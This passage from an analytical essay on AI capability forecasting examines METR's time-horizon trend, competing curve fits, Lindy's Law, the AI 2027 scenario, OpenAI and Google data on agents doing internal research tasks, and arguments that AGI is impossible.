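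A typical error of 5 minutes is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. METR's estimates for o3 range from 94 minutes on the original tasks to 121 on the new ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, gives about 110. Errors tend to shift the estimates for all models in the same direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single point, but these data cannot justify choosing between curves that differ by 13 minutes.

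### What METR measured next

Some evidence against the fitted ceiling was public before 9 February 2026, the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. In December, METR had published a time-horizon estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5, one of the 15 models in the fit, to 214 minutes. Both estimates had wide uncertainty intervals, however, so either model's true value could still have been below 200 minutes.

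METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its graph on 20 February, eleven days after the paper's date. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the model's time horizon as 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is well above the fitted ceiling.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the S-curve's ceiling |
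|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | n/a | about 12 |

The intervals are wide because strong models fail at too few of METR's tasks. Estimating a horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than it, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was extremely noisy. The Decoder reported that METR placed Mythos at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR warns on its page that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. The graph is therefore good evidence that horizons passed three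 hours, but much weaker evidence of how fast they grew in the spring of 2026.

METR published harder tasks on 20 November in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and is the source for the GPT-6 Astra figure, which it cites from The Information.

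At that pace, 50% horizons would reach one month of work (167 hours) in mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031. The exponential with a seven-month doubling time therefore also failed, but because it underestimated growth.

The two-part model did better than the single S-curve, but its projection was still too low. It followed METR's original exponential closely until about July 2026, when that trend would have given a horizon of about six hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. The model predicted that growth would start to level off in the second half of 2026, and the November doubling time shows no sign of this. But METR had only a lower bound for Mythos and then changed the tasks, so nobody can confidently calculate the pace between Mythos and GPT-6 Astra.

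Ge and colleagues had called their analysis a plausible alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal, and their February paper had a question as its title. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a stronger title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past, but says the goal is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. It now also calls for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts. That recommendation has held up better than the title's claim, since their S-curve failed within weeks of publication, partly because nobody had tested it on data held back from the fit.

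### Scott Alexander on calling the top

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the paper as his main example of a common mistake. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, but objects that this gives no reason to expect the curve to bend now, or below any particular level of ability.

Two of Alexander's examples are trends that forecasters repeatedly expected to level off too early. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, but they kept falling. Each year, solar power forecasters expected installations to level off, but they kept growing. His third example, the air speed record, did level off. Propellers gave way to jets and other engines, each with its own limit, until the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody had enough reason to pay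 for the next technology.

These examples show that forecasters can predict too early, for many years in a row, that a trend will level off. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Alexander chose two of them because the forecasts were wrong. A fair test would also count the trends that levelled off when forecasters expected them to. A forecaster who predicts every year that a trend is about to level off will be wrong every year until the last, even if the trend eventually does. Air speed fits the critics' argument better than Alexander's, since the whole series of technologies levelled off, as Modis expects computing to do.

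Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what drives it. An engineer could have calculated roughly where each type of aircraft engine would reach its limit, just as an epidemiologist can estimate when an epidemic will run out of people to infect. For anyone who does not trust such models of AI, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend of unknown cause will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

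#### Where the 22% comes from

Dating the current era of AI from 2019, Alexander expects the trend to continue for about seven more years and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two. The figure follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. Suppose the trend is a years old. It will last more than m further years only if those a years are less than a/(a + m) of its whole life. For a randomly timed observer, the probability of this is

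P(lasts more than m years) = a / (a + m).

With a = 7 and m = 2, the probability is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner. When m equals a, the probability is one half, so the median is seven years. Alexander calls seven years the average, but the distribution's average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. METR's doubling time has been much shorter since 2024, so a forecaster could treat the faster pace as a new trend that is only two years old. The same rule then gives a 50% chance that this trend ends within the next two years. Both starting dates are defensible, and the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

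The assumption of a random observer is also doubtful. People study a trend once it has become dramatic, and METR drew its graph only after horizons had been growing for six years. Someone who studies a trend because it has already grown a great deal may be more likely than a random observer to see it near its end.

Laplace's rule, which gave the odds of AGI from the record of failed forecasts, produces almost the same number here, 2/(7 + 2 + 1), or 20%. Both rules use only elapsed time. But AI forecasters also know a good deal about the growth of chips, power and spending, including reasons to expect training compute to grow more slowly after about 2027. They should give that knowledge more weight than either rule.

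Alexander's default is still a reply to the bare slogan that all exponentials bend, because the trend may not have to continue much longer to reach AGI. Going from a 40-hour task to a 2,000-hour one, about a year of work, takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at 3.6 months each. By Lindy's Law, the chance that the trend lasts that long is about 80% if it began in 2019 and 54% if it began in 2024. Critics who think it will stop sooner need a specific reason, as do forecasters who are nearly certain that it will continue.

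### Is each doubling worth the same?

AI's rate of improvement could change even if the line on METR's graph stayed perfectly straight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, reanalyses the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the relationship from the data.

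They found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes but rises almost in a straight line outside that range. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's graph shows both as a tenfold gain. The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree, so critics have little reason to discount recent gains on this basis.

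Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates, so the fitting procedure could not have created the trend. Their method gives each model an ability score and then converts it into a time horizon. When they skipped that conversion and only rescaled the scores, the results almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. Like a chess rating, the score is logarithmic in the odds of success, so progress that is exponential in hours is roughly linear in ability.

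Their findings make future changes in the graph harder to interpret. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks that take people weeks or months. If it rises steeply somewhere in that range, horizons could stall even while AI improves at the same pace as before. If it levels off again, a small improvement would lengthen horizons sharply. A bend in the graph might therefore reflect how difficulty varies across METR's tasks rather than a slowdown in AI.

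### Testing for acceleration

If the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking, an ordinary exponential will predict dates that are too late. Epoch AI's April 2026 study found faster progress on three of four measures, including METR's time horizons. The study compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means ordinary exponential growth.

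Epoch AI used a stricter method than Ge and colleagues. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. On the three accelerating measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data were not enough to determine the growth rate.

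None of the eight curves levels off, so the test could not have found an S-curve with a distant ceiling. It shows that growth had sped up by early 2026, but not how long the faster growth will last. The best fit is also consistent with Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning models were a distinct wave of progress. They thought that wave was nearly over, but the later measurements favour the view that it would continue.

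METR's graph covers only public models, so it may conceal a more recent acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) makes this point about Anthropic's capability index. Someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The faster trend becomes clear when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models.

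### AI 2027 and the infinite time horizon

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, drew on a forecast that gave substantial weight to growth faster than exponential. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this curve in 2025 because it reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

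4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + ... + 0.9^(n-1)) = 45 × (1 - 0.9^n) months.

The first ten doublings take about 29 months, and the infinitely many that follow take less than 16 more in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The formula does not include the length of the tasks an AI can do at the start. An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could already manage a week's work, provided their first doublings took equally long. The date also depends heavily on how much less time each doubling takes than the last, which nobody can measure precisely. If the reduction is 5% instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and if it is 15%, after 30 months.

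Because METR measures AI against people, an AI with limited abilities could still have an infinite time horizon. Its 50% horizon would be infinite if, at every task length, it could do at least half of the tasks that people can do. Horizons must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point if AI is ever to match people at work of every length. But this gives no reason to expect that doubling times have already begun to shrink by a constant 10% with each doubling.

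The published curve was too optimistic about 2025. According to a reader's comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), it put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. That is about a ninth of the predicted length, or more than three doublings behind. GPT-5 had already reached 25 minutes in August, so the 80% horizon barely grew while the 50% horizon doubled.

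The growth in 50% horizons since then does not establish the shape of the curve. The horizon doubled 5.3 times in roughly 20 months, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to a work week for GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026. A constant doubling time of 3.8 months fits this exactly, while a shrinking doubling time that started at 4.5 months would have produced 5.6 doublings. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

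Over the next twelve months, a constant doubling time would raise the horizon about ninefold, to nine weeks of work, while a shrinking doubling time would raise it more than seventyfold, to about a year and a half. METR could tell these outcomes apart if it had suitable tasks, but even in January 2026 it had human timings for only five tasks of eight hours or more.

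## Benchmark horizons against research work inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result, and most real work has neither. The growth in time horizons could therefore be real but a poor guide to when AI can do a job. Until September 2026, outsiders could hardly check this for AI research, the work that matters most to forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development. Then OpenAI published success rates for tasks its researchers gave to AI agents. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI extended its own data in November.

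*The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), by the futurist and science-fiction novelist Ramez Naam, compares these data with the forecasts. Naam doesn't distrust exponentials in general. The introduction to his essay on self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), credits him with foreseeing the boom in solar power, one of the trends that Scott Alexander says forecasters kept underestimating.

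### A gap of 33 or 41 times

Naam uses the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five. The third column of the table follows from his ratios.

| Company | 80% horizon on its own work | Estimate from benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

The benchmark estimates are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured directly. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index, so a forecaster can estimate a new model's horizon from its index score without running METR's tasks. An error of ten points in the conversion would make the estimate wrong by a factor of four, which is large but would still leave most of the gap.

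The 16-minute figure for OpenAI is longer than the company's own data imply because Naam raised the success rate to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers, or by broken tools. He found that the uncertainty about this adjustment hardly affected his conclusions.

Forecasters had expected some gap between benchmarks and real work. METR knew that an expert could often finish its tasks much faster than the people it timed, perhaps ten times faster, and *AI 2027* also allowed for a gap. But Naam calculates that the scenario's original curve, which had agents completing tasks several months long by now, is more than 100 times too high.

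A constant gap would delay a forecast by only about 18 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings and METR's latest pace is 3.6 months per doubling. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. Only OpenAI's data support this claim, since Google's chart covers a single period. Naam concludes that the famous charts may be right about benchmarks but mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He thinks the forecasters did their best without real-world data and should now use it.

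### How OpenAI scored its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report, gives success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own, grouped by how long each would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks are whatever OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate, so they change from month to month. According to OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier examined the agents' work and decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its graph of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counts anyone in the research organisation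 as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better, because a task that nobody can confirm as done is more likely to be a failure than a typical task. The successes also include tasks in which people intervened. In the September data, this happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

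Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about OpenAI's report.

| Work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
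| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

Completion rates differ less between broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. The low rate for serving code is surprising because benchmark scores have risen most in programming. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over tasks that agents mostly finish and tasks they mostly fail.

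### Fifty per cent or eighty

OpenAI's two rows are enough to calculate a rough time horizon with METR's logistic curve, rearranged as

ln(p / (1 - p)) = b ln(h / t),

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. On a logarithmic scale, the middles of the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart.

In March the left-hand side was -1.21 for the shorter tasks and -1.90 for the longer ones. It fell by 0.69 over one doubling, and because ln 2 is also 0.69, b was 1.0. The 50% horizon was therefore

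h = 2.83 × e^(-1.21/1.0) = 0.84 hours,

or about 50 minutes. In October the two values were -0.16 and -0.62, which gives a b of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months.

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), because success at 80% means odds of four to one. With b at 1.0, it was a quarter of the 50% horizon. By October the curve had become flatter and it was only an eighth. Most of the improvement at 50% therefore disappears at 80%:

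| Required success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

All three rows describe the same agents over the same seven months. Their 30% horizon grew as fast as METR's benchmark trend, while their 80% horizon barely grew. If each trend is extended, the 50% horizon reaches a month of work (167 hours) in the spring of 2029 and the 80% horizon reaches it in early 2041. METR's 50% trend reaches that length in mid-2027.

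The 80% figures are extrapolations, because no success rate in the data used here is above 46%. They depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and would reach a month of work in 2032. At 37%, the 80% horizon would be under 10 minutes, shorter than in March. The 50% horizon stays between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in all these cases. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is at least partly a coincidence, because he raised the success rates first and this calculation does not.

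Whether the gap with benchmarks is growing also depends on the reliability threshold. OpenAI's version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article. At five points per doubling, benchmark horizons should have grown about 3.8-fold between March and October. On the two-row calculation, the gap therefore nearly tripled at the 80% threshold, grew by about two-fifths at 50%, and did not grow at 30%. Naam's claim fits high reliability thresholds, but it isn't true of OpenAI's agents in general.

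On METR's benchmark, too, the 80% horizon stalled in late 2025 while the 50% horizon grew. But METR finds very similar trends at the two levels over the long run, so the slowdown at 80% may not last.

The right threshold depends on what happens when the agent fails. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task alone if the agent fails. At March's 23% success rate, the researcher spends 2.8 hours on average, barely less than without the agent. At October's 46%, the average is 2.1 hours, a saving of nearly 30%. An agent can be useful long before it is reliable, which may be why researchers value it so highly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have OpenAI's latest internal model than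 a mid-career engineer assisted by a 2024 model.

An agent needs to be more reliable if it replaces the researcher, because nobody is left to catch its failures. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That can be true of the same agents whose 80% horizon is a quarter of an hour. The October curve, if it holds for longer tasks, gives them about a one-in-five chance of completing a task of two working days. Forecasts of full automation need the high success threshold, where the data are weakest.

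### Why agents do worse on a company's own work

The people METR timed knew little about the projects they worked on. METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer and warns that someone familiar with the project would need less time. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who already know its code, correcting for that difference would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. The difference in familiarity is probably the largest single reason for the gap, but it can't explain why the gap would widen, since a constant factor lowers the line without changing its slope.

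The messiness of real work is another likely reason. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point in 2025 using METR's own messiness scale, which runs to 16. The longer benchmark tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds, from METR's own list, that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require conserving a limited resource and seldom penalize mistakes. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because OpenAI's agents also improved quickly on real tasks at the 50% level.

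Ambiguous requests could explain both the flatter curve and the lower success rate. Agents fail some requests, however short, because they misunderstand what the researcher wanted. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible as stated. Dividing OpenAI's success rates by 0.85 gives the rates on the remaining tasks, where the 80% horizon nearly doubles, from 17 minutes in March to 33 in October. The unadjusted horizon grew by less than a third. If 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, even on one-minute tasks.

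Naam has already allowed for some of this, so it cannot fully explain his result. Misunderstandings are also not always the researcher's fault. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. If a person would have understood the request, the failure should count against the agent's score.

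The third possibility is that researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. The report's data has a row for each task length, so longer tasks only move to another row, but harder tasks of the same length would lower the success rate in each row. The overall rate can fall even if agents improve at every kind of task. For example, if agents succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 15% of serving-code tasks, and four-fifths of the tasks are monitoring, their overall success rate is 59%. If they improve to 79% and 25% but the tasks are now evenly split, the overall rate drops to 52%.

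The bias could also run the other way, since researchers learn what agents are good at and may give them more of that work. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. It is impossible to tell from the published data which effect is larger. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same sample of past requests and having the same judge assess the results. Until somebody does this, the slow growth at 80% is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rely on benchmarks alone, but it does not reliably support a new trend line.

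### When people judge the work

The effect of automatic marking is easier to study separately. In March 2026 METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If they rejected half of the passing code at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable work only 50% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. METR's *Notes* conclude only that benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful agents are unless people give them feedback or find better ways to use them. A contributor whose code is rejected normally gets comments and tries again.

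METR's update in November 2026 included tasks that a program cannot grade. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Newsroom America also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Infobae notes that METR's study of Anthropic has the same limitation because it relies on easily checked tasks.

METR has also tried measuring AI progress in money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is more cost-effective than the person only below that budget. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1%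 reduction took a person around 16 hours, or about $2,500 with labour at $150 an hour.

The agents started from an advanced version of the contest's code and could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 of human effort behind the whole contest. At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of a person's work, far longer than the 16 minutes Naam found at OpenAI. The measures differ in many ways, including that an agent in the speedrun could time each attempt and check immediately whether it had helped.

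The experiment did not include the stronger models of the second half of 2026, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. It also tested agents working alone, while most researchers work with agents. People who know when to use an agent should in theory do better than either would alone, but METR previously found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. Measuring the benefit would take a controlled trial in which the same researchers work both with and without AI. METR says such a trial would be hard to organise but extremely informative.

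## The claim that AI will stay narrow

In OpenAI's figures, agents are improving at many kinds of computer work but remain unreliable at most of them. A critic can accept these figures and still expect AI to remain a set of narrow systems, because getting better at known tasks may never lead to general intelligence. Two groups of researchers claim mathematical support for this position. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence, because nobody can obtain an adequate model of it. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour from data would take an astronomical amount of computing. If either argument were sound, the disputes about chips, money and doubling times would hardly matter to forecasts of general intelligence.

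### Intelligence as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, began with conversation. They argued that no mathematical model can describe how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement one. An AGI would have to emulate human dialogue, so there can be no AGI. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) extends the argument to the whole mind. William Rapaport, the computer scientist and philosopher who had asked Simon about his chess prediction, works at the same university as Smith. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument roughly as follows:

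- AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
- The brain is a complex system.
- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- Nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
- AGI is therefore impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be written down in equations. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, evolves, and behaves differently in different contexts. They argue that faster chips would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained.

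The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once:

(1/T) ∫ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows.

Here X(t) is the quantity at time t, the integral runs from 0 to T, and E[X] is the average over all cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the economics literature. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a typical player, who has won and lost equally often, has about 0.5% of the starting amount.

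Landgrebe and Smith see the same danger in machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples. Statistical theory guarantees a similarly low error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. They think people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier sample represents, so good test results don't guarantee good performance later.

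### Does AGI need a model of the brain?

The gamble is a poor example of something mathematics cannot capture, since two multipliers and a coin describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity. Human behaviour has many patterns, including grammar, habits and the rules of chess, and the definition of ergodicity does not establish whether there are enough of them for a machine to learn from.

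The argument from training also does not show that a model will fail on new cases, only that its success is not guaranteed. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to unfamiliar situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. As strict materialists, they accept that a physical system has this ability.

Some physicalists conclude that a computer could do what a brain does, based on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that simulating a brain would require its exact equations and the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only the life history of one brain. This is a good reply to proposals to build AGI by copying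 a brain particle by particle, but no AI company plans to do that.

Landgrebe and Smith also make an important concession in it: they claim only that nobody can ever obtain the necessary models of the brain's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Rapaport had already found the same weakness in the book. Landgrebe and Smith cite the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They use it as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof about complex systems. In Rapaport's view, they show only that no currently known method can model such systems fully. To rule out future methods, they appeal to the opinions of leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

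Rapaport also objects to the premise that AGI requires emulating the brain. An emulation copies how a system works inside, whereas AGI only has to perform within the range of human ability, by whatever means. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly without understanding feathers. Evolution is an even better example, because it produced intelligence without a model of it. Similarly, developers train neural networks by specifying a measure of success and letting the training process adjust billions of numbers, without writing down equations for language.

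Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that machines can partly emulate the mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather, so the disagreement is about how good a partial model has to be. In the book, they say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that this is unattainable in a complex environment. Rapaport asks why a car should have to be perfect when human drivers are not. Waymo's reported safety record supports him. An imperfect model has been good enough to drive in city traffic, which is an open environment full of people.

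### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take almost the opposite starting point. They assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They then ask how hard it would be to find that program by learning from examples.

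Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. The examples contain no errors. She may use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed length K, such that

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

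Here s is a situation described in at most n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of random choice. The extra term ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose 10 of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate. Random choice then succeeds 1% of the time, and if n = 1,000 and ε(n) = 1/n^2, the program has to succeed only 1.0001% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

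The proof that this is intractable uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw examples that each pair a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must determine which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

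Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

- Suppose that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists.
- Run it on the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
- Test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the whole procedure many times, and keep the best program.
- If that program does clearly better than chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

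A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would provide a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which cannot exist, so the method cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its substantive capacities, such as language or reasoning. They describe existing systems as "decoys" that look human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. They also argue that developers could not model the mind piece by piece, because fitting the pieces together would be intractable.

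Van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than the claim that AI will stay narrow, since they deny that machines can approximate even a single broad ability. But it is weaker than Landgrebe and Smith's in another way, because van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like program is possible in principle and deny only that anyone could find it with realistic resources.

### What the proof assumes about people

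The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the theorem does not establish this conclusion, because D has two meanings. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every such distribution. To reach their conclusion about AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that no fast method can learn.

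Learning every possible distribution is much harder than learning human behaviour. A short cryptographic program can scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody can predict its next output from millions of earlier ones. A learner that must handle every distribution would have to handle this one too. Human behaviour is more predictable. For example, someone who asks for the salt at dinner usually gets it, and chess players make legal moves.

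Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to classify these pictures, which computers have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Because the proof seems to rule out such easy tasks, it cannot establish that AGI is out of reach.

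Repairing the proof would be difficult, because someone would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images, for example, start with a structure that suits natural pictures. Guerzhoy considers whether people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, which would put some unlearnable cases into the data. But people have limited working memory and mostly use known procedures, for which code already exists. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI unachievable, not to have shown that it is achievable.

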